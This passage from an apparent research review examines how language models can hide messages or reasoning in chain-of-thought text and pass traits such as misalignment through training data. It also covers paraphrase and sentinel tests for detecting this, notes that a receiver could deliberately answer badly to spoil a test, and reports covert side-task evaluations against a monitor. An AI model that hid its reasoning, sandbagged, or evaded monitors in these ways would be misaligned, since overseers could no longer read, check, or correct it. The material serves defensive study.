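| None | 51.2 | 3.5 | 0.93 |
| First comparison paraphraser | 51.2 | 2.6 | 0.95 |
| Second comparison paraphraser | 51.1 | 15.6 | 0.70 |
| Trained only to preserve answers and format | 51.2 | 4.5 | 0.91 |
| Also trained to reduce the gap | 51.1 | 48.0 | 0.06 |

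The receiver gained as much from every paraphrased version as from the original, so none of the paraphrasers closed the channel. In the published samples, the rewriter that only had to preserve answers copied the reasoning almost word for word, including the codewords. The rewriter trained to reduce the gap changed "Starting state: Sun" to "Starting state: Heads (H)" and named the real side after each flip.

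The coded text alone doesn't show which word means heads. A line such as "Different side → Moon" would be just as consistent if heads and tails were swapped throughout. The rewriter saw only the reasoning, not the puzzle, so it probably learned the codewords' meanings from its reward, which depended on the correct answers. A general paraphraser doesn't have that source of information.

The sentinel, by contrast, sees the puzzle, including which side the coin starts on. It can sometimes break the code without a rewriter if it reasons for long enough. When Anwar and colleagues raised the limit on how long two sentinels could reason about text that used "Sun" and "Moon", the sentinels worked out the meanings more often and the gap narrowed.

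### What the trained rewriter needs

The method needs access to the receiver throughout training, because the receiver's answers determine the reward. A developer who is worried about hidden codes in a chain of thought has this access, since the receiver is the developer's own model. A bank may not have access if it suspects that its summarizing model is sending hidden signals to another company's model.

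It also needs a task that depends on the hidden information and has known answers. If the coded reasoning had contained a second message that didn't affect the coin puzzle, the rewriter's reward would have been the same whether it translated that message or dropped it. The experiment used one kind of puzzle and one small codebook. A sender that continued to learn might adopt new codewords, and the rewriter would then need more training.

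The method also requires the receiver to cooperate. If the receiver deliberately answered badly during the test, it would appear to gain little from the text, and the reward would no longer train the rewriter to expose anything. Anwar and colleagues think this would be hard to do unnoticed, because the receiver would have to match the performance of a sentinel it may have no information about. They suggest hiding the sentinel's identity or using several sentinels.

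Translation works well for a chain of thought, because the developer wants to keep the useful reasoning and be able to read it. It is a poor way to keep a secret from the receiver, such as the applicant's birthplace, because the translated text still contains it. The bank would have to check the translation and withhold the text before the second model saw it.

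## Using paraphrase to test whether a model hides its reasoning

Rewriting can also help a developer find out whether a model depends on a code. If a model hides useful information in its wording, rewording its chain of thought should make its answers worse. If they don't get worse, the useful information was probably in the meaning, which a faithful paraphrase keeps.

Lanham and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by replacing a model's chain of thought with a paraphrase and checking whether accuracy fell. Accuracy hardly changed on most tasks, so they found no sign that the model relied on the exact phrasing of its reasoning. But their model was older than today's reasoning models, which developers train with a great deal of reinforcement learning to reason at length. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives such training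 as a reason to expect hidden codes.

Paraphrasing a reasoning model's text while the model is still writing is hard because the model then has to continue from text in an unfamiliar style. Roger, who ran the 2023 experiments with Greenblatt, encountered this problem at Anthropic in 2025. In an exploratory trial, asking the model to divide its thoughts into labelled blocks lowered its accuracy on mathematics problems by 7 percentage points, even without paraphrasing. A drop in accuracy after block-by-block paraphrasing would therefore be weak evidence of a hidden code. Roger instead trained new copies of the model on paraphrased reasoning, so that the new style would be normal for them.

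### Training on paraphrased reasoning

Roger started with 10,000 chains of thought in which an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had correctly solved a math problem. He used an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to paraphrase them, with some randomness in the word choice. The instructions for paraphrasing included rules for standardizing the text. Roger discarded about a tenth of the pairs because the paraphrase was at least 25% longer or shorter than the original.

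He then trained one copy of the base model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet before reinforcement learning, on the original chains of thought and another on the paraphrases. In the final test, each copy wrote its own reasoning in the style it had learned, without a paraphraser, and gave 1,500 answers to problems from MATH, a standard set of competition questions. If the paraphraser had removed a useful code, the copy trained on paraphrases could not have learned it and should have done worse. Its accuracy was only about 1.4 percentage points lower.

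In the published samples, the paraphraser replaced varied expressions of doubt with a few stock phrases but kept most equations, in the same order. It also introduced errors. In one chain of thought, the model paused to double-check a correct calculation, but the paraphraser rewrote the passage so that the model first called the calculation wrong.

In a variant, Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased each chain of thought in several pieces, with slightly different instructions. The style became less consistent, and accuracy was slightly lower than with the main paraphrases, though the comparison is inexact because Roger did not discard pairs of unequal length here. He also trained four weaker base models. They did much worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, but training on paraphrases instead of originals again made little difference.

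Other controls tested whether the reasoning was necessary. Copies that answered without a chain of thought did badly. So did copies that Roger trained to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, which gave them plenty of room for internal calculation but no text about the problem.

Deleting random words is a cruder way to break a fragile code. For one of the weaker base models, deleting 5% of the words from the training text lowered accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% lowered it much more. Accuracy fell about as much with the originals as with the paraphrases. It should have fallen more with the originals if they had contained a fragile code that the paraphrases lacked. But base models are also poor at imitating badly damaged text of any kind, and Roger considers this evidence ambiguous.

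### How much a code could still contribute

A small gap doesn't mean that a code contributes little, because the paraphraser may have removed only part of it. Suppose a code adds E percentage points to accuracy, and paraphrasing removes a share q of that benefit. The gap between the two copies is then g = qE, so

E = g / q.

Roger read the paraphrases and judged that the paraphraser had broken at least a fifth of any link between wording and reasoning. With g = 1.4 and q = 0.2, a code could add at most 7 points, compared with more than 50 for a full chain of thought.

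| Share of the benefit that paraphrasing removes | Code's contribution if the gap is 1.4 points | Code's contribution if the gap is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.4 | 5 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 10 |
| 20% | 7 | 25 |
| 5% | 28 | No useful limit |

Roger wrote that a gap of about 5 points in a future model would worry him a lot. On his assumption, with a gap that size, a code could account for 25 points, or about half of what the chain of thought adds.

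The estimate of one fifth is a judgement rather than a measurement. It also assumes that the share of wording changed equals the share of the benefit lost, but a code with error correction could lose a fifth of its symbols and still work perfectly. If both copies were right about 90% of the time and their answers were independent, the measured gap could easily be 2 points too low by chance. A true gap of 3.5 points would raise the limit from 7 points to nearly 18.

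Roger added that accuracy may be a poor measure of how much reasoning is hidden. A few visible steps might account for most of the 50 points, and the model could still be doing a good deal of hidden reasoning that adds little to the score.

One reader of his results objected that a consistent rewording might leave a code fully usable. Suppose the model always writes an equation after a numbered list, and the paraphraser turns every numbered list into a bulleted one. The new copy can learn to write an equation after a bulleted list. Swapping every "earns" for "makes" has the same effect.

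Roger replied that a paraphraser breaks the link if it uses one kind of list everywhere or picks between them at random, and that his seemed to do some of both. He acknowledged that nobody knew how close his paraphraser came to a consistent rewording. The piece-by-piece paraphrases were less consistent, so they should have preserved less of such a code. They did give slightly lower accuracy, but an inconsistent style may also be harder to learn.

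### Anthropic's tests of later models

Anthropic has repeated the test on two more capable models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes the newer test.

| | Early Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of thought | 10,000 | 11,000 | 9,000 |
| Paraphraser | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
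| Test questions | MATH | AIME 2025, a mathematics competition | Internal mathematics benchmark |
| Accuracy of the two copies | About 1.4 points apart | Very similar | Very similar |

With new instructions, Sonnet 4 copied long passages less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had. It was also much weaker than the models it paraphrased, but it was related to them, since they were all Claude models.

Because the test is expensive, Anthropic used chains of thought from versions of the model that had not finished training. Most of the reinforcement learning was already complete, and Anthropic expects that a code would emerge gradually.

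Anthropic infers that whatever Sonnet 4 failed to preserve had contributed little to Opus 4.6's performance. It concludes that people can probably understand most of the information Opus 4.6 uses in mathematics. That conclusion assumes that people can understand whatever Sonnet 4 preserves, but a code in the order of the steps might survive paraphrasing without any reader noticing it.

In a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, Anthropic uses the result to support its view that the model cannot reliably hide step-by-step reasoning in its chain of thought. The company still has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of its reasoning. If Opus 4.6 leaves a subject out of the text, however, it has to do any thinking about that subject internally, which greatly limits how sophisticated the thinking can be.

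Opus 4.6 can do some useful calculation this way, since its answers improve a little when a meaningless sequence such as "1 2 3" replaces its reasoning. But Anthropic explains that this calculation runs almost entirely in parallel, so the model can't build one step on another as it does in a written chain of thought.

Paraphrasing can't detect what a model never wrote down, so a model can pass the paraphrase test and still conceal a good deal. In another of Anthropic's tests, models had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26%.

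Anthropic expects the result to hold beyond mathematics, because mathematics is one of the subjects where hidden step-by-step reasoning should help most. That argument is good for codes that make reasoning more efficient but weaker for codes that conceal something, since a model has no reason to hide how it solves a math problem. The private codes in Skaf and colleagues' experiments arose because training penalized open reasoning. Anthropic says it tries to avoid such penalties, although a technical error let the content of the reasoning affect rewards in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training episodes.

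A reader raised a similar objection to Roger's test, pointing out that a model has little need to compress its reasoning if training doesn't penalize length. Roger answered that some people had expected dense codes even under mild pressure, because English is so inefficient for recording calculations. He said his results mostly ruled this out, but agreed that the test was worth repeating on chains of thought with a tighter length limit.

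Anwar and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only leading AI developer to have publicly reported tests of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, have no separate section on encoded reasoning. In the September card, however, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling what appears in its own chain of thought and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

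### Why either result is ambiguous

Anwar and colleagues argue that the test has trouble supporting any conclusion, because each possible result has an innocent explanation and a worrying one.

| Result | Explanations with a hidden code | Explanations without a hidden code |
|---|---|---|
| The two copies do equally well | The paraphrases still contain the code, or neither copy learned it | The model relied only on ordinary reasoning |
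| The copy trained on paraphrases does worse | The paraphraser removed a code that the model needed | The paraphraser damaged the reasoning, or its style was harder to learn |

The test needs a paraphraser that keeps all the legitimate reasoning and destroys every code. No paraphraser can do both when the message is hidden in the meaning, and the two aims conflict in practice even for codes in formatting and wording. Anwar and colleagues planted six codes in loan summaries. A paraphraser with instructions adapted from Roger's left five at least partly readable, and a more aggressive one damaged the content.

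The training step is another problem, because a code that helps the original model may be too hard for a new copy to learn from about 10,000 examples. This is plausible, since half of the models that Schulz and colleagues trained on worked examples of hidden reasoning did not master it within the experiment. If the code is too hard to learn, both copies would do equally well, however much the original model relied on it.

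The test also assumes that the model learned its code during reinforcement learning. A base model that already knew the code might keep using it after training on either version.

### What the test can still rule out

The two copies would show a clear gap in performance if the original model got much of its accuracy from details of wording, the paraphraser destroyed those details, and a new copy could learn to use them from the original text. If the copies do equally well, at least one of these three conditions is false. A developer who wants to conclude that the model has no important code in its wording therefore needs separate evidence that the paraphraser destroys enough of the wording's detail and that a new copy could learn such a code.

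In Roger and Greenblatt's experiments with simple codes, the paraphraser let few hidden bits through. If Claude's reasoning contained a dense code in its choice of words, Sonnet 4 would probably have removed much of it. The same can't be assumed of codes in the order of the steps or in the choice of which approaches to try, as in Schulz and colleagues' knapsack problems. Roger also acknowledged that paraphrasing would miss reasoning hidden in meaning, but guessed that current models hide as little reasoning there as they do in wording.

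A developer could learn more about the training step by comparing the copy trained on the originals with the model that wrote them. If the copy is much less accurate, it may have failed to learn a code, although reinforcement learning could also have given the original model other advantages. If both this copy and the one trained on paraphrases match the original model's accuracy, then a new model can reach that accuracy without anything the paraphraser removed.

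Even this would not show whether the code had once mattered. Roger suggests that a code might help a model discover good ways of reasoning during reinforcement learning, but become unnecessary once another model can copy them. He adds that high accuracy after paraphrasing would still be surprising in that case, because the code would have to be very useful for learning but of little use afterwards.

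The natural check on a drop in accuracy is to paraphrase text known to contain no hidden code and train a copy of the model on it. If accuracy falls by the same amount, damage to the reasoning or an awkward new style is enough to explain the original drop.

Anwar and colleagues acknowledge limits to their experiments. They planted their codes with worked examples, whereas codes that arise in reinforcement learning may be less sharply defined and easier to destroy. Loan summaries also allow more freedom in what to say than mathematics does. The experiments therefore show that paraphrasing can fail, but not how often. The researchers also tested only the paraphrasing step, using a small open model, and did not train new copies on the results. It is still unknown how much of a real code Sonnet 4 would remove from Claude's mathematics.

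The most direct check would be to run the whole procedure on a model with a known code. A developer could train a model to depend on hidden steps in its wording, confirm that changing those steps spoils its answers, and then see whether the two new copies differ. If they didn't, similar scores for a model like Opus 4.6 would be weak evidence that it has no hidden code. If the copies did differ, the developer could replace Roger's estimate of one fifth with the measured difference, at least for codes like the planted one.

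### Comparing two readers instead

An auditor could instead measure the steganographic gap between the suspect model and an uninformed sentinel. This doesn't require a perfect paraphraser or training new copies of the model on the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues found a positive gap for all six codes they planted, including those that survived paraphrasing.

The method depends heavily on the sentinel. In one of these tests, the sentinel was right only 47.8% of the time, because the summaries were written in a style it had not seen in training. When the researchers told it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65.2%. Almost a third of the measured gap came from the unfamiliar style rather than the code. For the most capable models, an equally capable sentinel may not exist. Anwar and colleagues recommend using several sentinels of different strengths,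 since a gap that remains even with very capable ones is harder to explain by a difference in ability.

Both methods can miss a code that is irrelevant to the task. An auditor using the steganographic gap can choose the task, but Anthropic's test measures only mathematics scores.

Anthropic's method is less vulnerable to deliberate underperformance. It uses reasoning that the suspect model wrote during training, when correct answers earned rewards. The final comparison tests only new copies of the model, so the suspect model can't spoil it by answering badly.

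Developers can also combine the two methods. Anwar and colleagues suggest measuring the steganographic gap before and after paraphrasing to check whether the paraphraser has removed a code. If the gap persists in the paraphrased text, a developer could conclude little from equal scores after training. This check takes less compute than training two copies of a large model, so it makes sense to do it first.

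## Traits that pass to a model through its training data

Paraphrasing can ruin a private code because the receiver relies on particular words. In subliminal learning, a model can acquire a trait from another model's text, even though the text never mentions the trait and neither model encodes or decodes a message. Training on the text adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it writes more like the other model, and it can acquire the trait in the process.

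### The owl experiment

Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and published their results in *Nature* in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the basic experiment with open models. They instruct a language model, the teacher, to love owls. They then ask it to continue lists of random numbers, and they discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. Next, they train a student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. Finally, they ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 ways.

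Gisler and colleagues report that in the original experiment, the student chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the untrained model did. Computer code and worked mathematics solutions could also pass on traits. Earlier training had made one teacher broadly misaligned, meaning that it behaved harmfully in many situations. Students trained on its number lists became misaligned too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations.

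The effect varies widely between traits. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) trained students on number lists from teachers that each preferred a particular animal. With one small Qwen model, lists from a teacher that preferred eagles raised the student's probability of naming the eagle by 51.2 percentage points, but lists from a teacher that preferred elephants lowered the probability of naming the elephant by 21.5 points. Students' preferences also shifted when the teacher had no favourite animal, especially for animals that the model already named often. Experiments therefore need a comparison student trained on a neutral teacher's data.

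A student may also acquire a trait that only resembles the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could make the student's likelihood of answering "green" rise more than its likelihood of answering "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 comparisons, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite, relative to how likely each answer had been before training. A developer who tested only for the teacher's exact trait could conclude too early that rewriting had stopped the transfer.

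Whether the trait appears can also depend on the test setting. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using an opening instruction that called the model ChatGPT. When the test included the same instruction, up to 97.9% of the trained model's answers mentioned wolves. Without it, about 13% did, close to the original model's 8.9%. A student that doesn't show the trait in one setting may therefore still have it.

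### Why a shared starting point matters

A toy model has only two weights, *a* and *b*, which both start at zero. Its liking for owls is *a*, and the number it writes is *a* + *b*. Someone makes a teacher by raising *a* to 1, so the teacher writes 1 instead of 0. A student starts from the original weights and trains only on the teacher's number. The standard training method, gradient descent, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Both weights affect the number equally, so they rise together until *a* = *b* = 0.5. The student now writes 1, as the teacher does, and has half the teacher's liking for owls.

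A model with different internal connections might output *b* − *a* instead. Training it on the same number would result in *a* = −0.5 and *b* = 0.5, and would reduce its preference for owls.

The same reasoning works for large models. Let Δ be the small change in weights that turned the original model into the teacher. For any training example, let J be the matrix that describes how small changes in the weights affect the output. The teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ. If training minimizes the squared error, one small step of size η changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

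Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the example is about, and it is zero only if the teacher's change had no effect on that output. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) credit Cloud and colleagues with the general theorem that a sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher.

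The argument holds only if the teacher and student start from the same weights, because otherwise the same J doesn't describe both. With different starting weights, the overlap can be positive or negative, as in the example with *b* − *a*. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) adds that even with the same starting weights, training on some kinds of input transfers almost nothing, because those inputs depend on very different features of the network.

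The theorem covers only a single small training step and the weights as a whole. It doesn't guarantee that a particular trait will appear after thousands of steps. Real students also usually train on sampled words, which carry less information than the teacher's full probabilities.

### How far traits pass between different models

Cloud and colleagues found little or no transfer between unrelated models, so many researchers treated a shared starting point as a requirement. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since shown, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, that transfer can occur without one. They trained students on number lists from teachers with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs, then counted the students that named the target animal with a higher probability than every comparison student.

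| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but a different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo models with different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
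| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models was usually much weaker, but it happened far too often to be chance. The medians also exclude students that did not beat the comparison group. A few pairs showed much stronger transfer than the median, with a rise of up to 18.9 points between a Pythia and an OLMo model. The models were small, and the strongest results between different Pythia models often required so much training that the students got worse at ordinary language.

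Tang and colleagues also studied a form of training in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next word. A preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Rewriting can't help here, because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities rather than from teacher-written text. Only a few of these probabilities were for animal names, but they contributed a lot to the transfer. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely next words, excluding animal names removed almost all transfer from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

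### Three accounts of the mechanism

Zur and colleagues (2025) proposed that subliminal learning depends on entangled tokens. A language model has far more tokens in its vocabulary than internal dimensions to distinguish them, so making one token more likely can also make an unrelated one more likely. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) gives "owl" and "087" as an example. A teacher model that favors owls would write "087" slightly too often, and a student model that learned to do the same would become more likely to write "owl".

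Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that traits still passed to students that trained only on tokens without such links. They traced the signal to a small number of divergence tokens, which occur where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. After "412, 533", for example, an owl-loving teacher might continue with a 6 and a cat-loving one with a 7. When the researchers left the divergence tokens out of training, most of the transfer disappeared, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026).

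The third account is that the student learns something like a steering vector from these tokens, a fixed set of numbers that pushes a model's behaviour in one direction when added to its internal activity. The experiments in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* suggest that an instruction to love cats acts much like such a vector, and that training gives the student a similar one. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, the student picked up almost none of the trait. Undoing the corresponding change in a trained student removed more than half of the trait. Preferences for animals whose vectors had little effect when added directly to the model also tended not to pass to students.

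Hadley and Gultepe obtained a different result. When they gave a teacher model a preference for cats by adding a vector, the student model learned that vector. When they used a written instruction instead, the student learned the preference, but the researchers could not find a vector for it. The two studies used different models and measurement methods, so their results may not fully contradict each other.

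Hadley and Gultepe also found evidence that much of the link between animals and numbers is accidental and specific to one set of weights. They added random noise to a model's weights, then used the same noisy model as teacher and student. If the link depended on meaning, for example if a cat-loving model wrote more nines because cats supposedly have nine lives, the noise should have blurred the association and weakened the transfer. Instead, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model.

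It is also unclear how much the effect depends on the training method. Most experiments use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and concluded that it was an artifact of LoRA. But Tang and colleagues observed it after training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

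These accounts give some reason to expect rewriting to work. If the signal lies in a few accidental word choices, a paraphraser that uses its own wording should disrupt it, even if nobody has located the signal. Whether it does depends on the paraphraser and the text being paraphrased.

### When the biased model does the paraphrasing

The dolphin experiment by Gisler and colleagues shows how a trait can enter text through paraphrasing. Claude, which was not told to love any animal, wrote the original sentences. GPT-4.1 nano, which was told to love one animal, then paraphrased each sentence many times. Another copy of GPT-4.1 nano trained on 10,000 of these paraphrases.

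The researchers used a second model to score how faithful each paraphrase was, from 0 to 1, and discarded any that scored 0.95 or less. For sentences unrelated to animals, they also removed paraphrases that contained words associated with the animal. A third model checked the accepted paraphrases for the dolphin and eagle teachers and rejected about 2% or fewer.

In a second version, the original sentences insulted the teacher's favourite animal. One described dolphins as vicious bullies, and the dolphin-loving teacher had to paraphrase it faithfully.

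| Teacher's favourite animal | Rise with unrelated sentences (percentage points) | Rise with insulting sentences (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not statistically significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 | Not tested |

All figures are relative to a student trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. A neutral model's paraphrases of the insults did not significantly increase the preference for dolphins, so frequent mention of dolphins doesn't explain the result. Softer wording is also unlikely to explain it, because the researchers found only seven accepted paraphrases that softened or reversed an insult to dolphins, about 0.3% of the sample they checked.

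They also looked for words that the dolphin-loving teacher used unusually often. "Wave" appeared five times in its paraphrases and once in the neutral ones, but each use fitted its sentence, as in a description of sound. However, only models, not people, checked how faithful the paraphrases were, and they could have missed small differences in meaning.

The trait in this experiment came from the paraphraser, so the experiment doesn't test whether paraphrasing can clean data. The result is also consistent with the limit for an ideal rewriter, because the biased teacher's instructions contained the message.

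### When someone rewords the prompts

Schrodi and colleagues reworded the prompts in the student's training examples but left the teacher's answers unchanged. Gisler and colleagues report that this reduced transfer. Hadley and Gultepe cite the same work as evidence that paraphrasing destroys the signal, but the experiment doesn't show the effect of rewording the answers.

A new prompt could weaken transfer in two ways. The teacher chooses each token based on everything before it, including the prompt, so a new prompt may break the connection between an answer and the context that produced it. The student may also tie the trait to the new wording, making the trait less likely to appear in other settings. Nief and colleagues' results with different opening instructions are an example of this dependence on wording.

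Yanagisawa and colleagues tested reworded prompts as a defence. Their teacher models wrote step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers had GPT-5 write 5,184 versions of the standard formatting instructions, then replaced the instructions in each prompt with a randomly chosen version. They left the problems and solutions unchanged.

The students still acquired animal preferences in many of the combinations of model and animal tested. Rewording the prompt evidently isn't a reliable defence, at least when the changes are this small. The answers still contain the teacher's own words, and the student trains on them at every step.

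### When an unrelated model rewrites the answers

A developer who wants to clean a dataset would more naturally have an unrelated model with no bias of its own paraphrase the answers. If that model were an ideal paraphraser, the student could learn nothing about the teacher's trait from the wording, because the limit for an ideal paraphraser applies to a student in training as it does to any other receiver.

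Traits transfer weakly between unrelated models, which suggests that little of the signal is in the text's meaning. Suppose a teacher model that loves dolphins wrote text with a faint but recognizable leaning toward the sea. Models from other families could recognize that leaning too, so training on the original text should make them somewhat fond of dolphins. If it doesn't, the signal probably lies in details that affect only models with weights similar to the teacher's. A paraphrasing model unrelated to the teacher would be unlikely to preserve those details, and would replace many of them with its own habits.

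A failed transfer isn't conclusive evidence, though, because the second model may be bad at acquiring traits. Tang and colleagues found that some versions of a model were good at passing on preferences but bad at acquiring them, while others showed the opposite pattern. A developer could reduce this problem by testing several unrelated student models.

A real paraphraser also keeps some of the original text, and names, figures, equations and short quotations are especially likely to survive. If the surviving text includes divergence tokens, a weak signal may remain. Training can accumulate that signal over thousands of examples, much as a detector accumulates faint evidence of a keyed watermark.

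Lists of numbers are the extreme case, because a paraphraser can't put "412, 533, 654" in other words. A faithful one would keep the same numbers in the same order, though it could replace the commas with spaces.

In a more drastic change to the data, Cloud and colleagues, and later Schrodi and colleagues, shuffled numbers between a teacher model's answers. This kept the full set of numbers but destroyed their order and their connection to the prompts. Trait transfer fell sharply in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma, so most of the signal seemed to lie in the sequences rather than in how often each number appeared.

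Tang and colleagues got different results in smaller models. They counted how often each number came first in 10,000 lists from a biased teacher, then replaced every number in the unbiased model's lists with a random draw from those frequencies. The new lists had none of the teacher's sequences, but they kept 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Canonicalizing the lists by sorting their numbers would not change the frequencies, so it might block little of the transfer in some models and much of it in others.

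The most direct test of whether an unrelated paraphraser can block a trait would start with ordinary prose written by a biased teacher. A clean model from another family would paraphrase it, and a fresh copy of the teacher's original model would train on the paraphrases. For comparison, other students would train on the unaltered prose and on paraphrases of a neutral teacher's prose. If the trait passed through the unaltered prose but not through the paraphrases, the paraphraser would have closed the channel for that trait. Neither Gisler and colleagues nor Yanagisawa and colleagues ran this experiment, so the evidence for the prediction is mainly indirect.

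### A trait that survives paraphrasing

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found an effect between unrelated models that survived even when a different model paraphrased every answer.

The effect can cross between model families, which suggests that it may depend on meaning. Gisler and colleagues point out that earlier natural-language data that passed traits between families still contained associations with those traits after filtering. Such associations could be too faint to notice in any one answer. A faithful paraphraser would preserve them for the same reason it preserved "six years" in the bank's loan summary.

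Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, looked for such associations in whole datasets. They used a program to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the numbers for clean answers to the same prompts, and averaged the differences over the dataset. They then found the 20 terms closest to this average in a vocabulary of several hundred topics.

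When they had clean answers from the same model that wrote the biased ones, a term related to the hidden topic appeared among the 20 in 97% of cases, and terms related to a wrong topic appeared in 7%. The Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.83. When they didn't know which model had written the dataset and used clean answers from other models, the coefficient fell to 0.46, with related terms appearing in 57% of cases and wrong-topic terms in 11%.

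The method often identified only the general subject. For example, words such as "spirituality" showed that a dataset leaned toward religion, but not that the religion was Catholicism. A representation that used each word's context worked better than one that only averaged word meanings, so a surplus of telltale words doesn't fully explain the result.

These findings make residual meaning a plausible explanation, but don't prove that it caused the effect. Jürß and Liò analysed the original answers, not paraphrased versions. Their method also can't distinguish praise for a subject from criticism of it, but the students acquired a favourable attitude. The same topic appeared in different vocabulary depending on which model wrote the data, so wording and meaning are hard to separate here.

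A stronger test would measure a dataset's leaning before and after several paraphrasers rewrote the text. If the explanation is right, the leaning should survive along with the effect, and paraphrases that reduce one should reduce the other. If the leaning vanished but the effect remained, something else would have to explain the effect, perhaps words that the paraphrasers copied.

Jürß and Liò cite Shah and colleagues (2026), who distinguish a semantic effect, which can pass between unrelated models, from the non-semantic effect in ordinary subliminal learning. On this view, the surviving trait doesn't contradict the prediction that an unrelated paraphraser will remove the usual owl or dolphin preference. But the same dataset may contain both kinds of signal, and a developer wouldn't know beforehand which was present.

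### Replacing the answers instead of rewording them

Re-sampling can remove both kinds of signal from the answers. The developer keeps the prompts, discards everything the suspect teacher wrote, and has a clean, unrelated model answer them instead. As long as the prompts and the selection of examples don't depend on the teacher, the new answers contain no information about its trait.

The new text has to come from a source free of the teacher's influence in every respect. In Tang and colleagues' random number lists, the new draws were independent of the teacher's sequences but used the teacher's frequencies, which preserved much of the preference. In the comparison group, the numbers came from the unbiased model, and the students acquired no such preference from the teacher.

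Some subsets of an otherwise ordinary dataset can also pass on a trait, according to work by Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) that Egan and colleagues cite. If a developer lets the suspect model choose which examples to keep, the data may therefore still carry some of that model's influence, even if another model wrote every example.

If developers use the teacher only as a convenient source of ordinary text, another model may work equally well. But developers often train on a teacher's answers to transfer its skills, a process called distillation, and re-sampling discards those skills along with the trait. Paraphrasing would keep more of the skills, but also more of any bias in what the answers say.

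The replacement model also has traits of its own. If it is unrelated to the student, these traits are less likely to pass through accidental details of wording, but they can still pass through the meaning of the text. A replacement from the student's own family would need a more careful check.

### Changing the training instead of the text

A developer who needs the teacher's answers can leave them unchanged and limit what the student picks up from them. Yanagisawa and colleagues propose "liminal training", which adds a penalty when the student's predictions move away from the original model's. The penalty stays at full strength for the first of three passes through the data, then falls gradually to zero. This holds back all changes early on and gives the student more freedom to learn the task later.

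With number lists, ordinary training raised the target animal's probability by an average of 3.0 percentage points, and liminal training raised it by 0.2. With mathematics solutions, the average increase was 3.32 points under ordinary training and 0.85 under liminal training. The students' accuracy on mathematics rose by 22.2 points with liminal training, compared with 23.0 with ordinary training.

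Some results were weaker than those averages. In a Gemma model, ordinary training on a wolf-loving teacher's solutions raised the probability of "wolf" from about 3% to 57%. With liminal training, it was still 23%. A Llama model lost 7.3 points of its accuracy gain. Even so, liminal training balanced skill against unwanted preference better than reworded prompts did. Yanagisawa and colleagues did not compare it with paraphrasing the solutions, and they could not reliably produce subliminal misalignment to test it on.

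Egan and colleagues designed STIFLE, a method for looking for the trait without knowing in advance what it is. A suspect teacher writes datasets for several tasks, and the developer trains a separate copy of the same original model on each. The developer then subtracts the original weights from each trained copy's weights to get its weight update. If the teacher imposes one trait on everything it writes, the same small change should appear in every update, while changes related to skills should vary between tasks.

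Suppose four updates have trait components of 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 and skill components of 2, 2, 6 and 6. The averages are 1 for the trait and 4 for the skill, so the average update points mainly toward the skill. But the variances are 0.01 and 4, so dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 1 for the skill. The result points almost entirely toward the trait.

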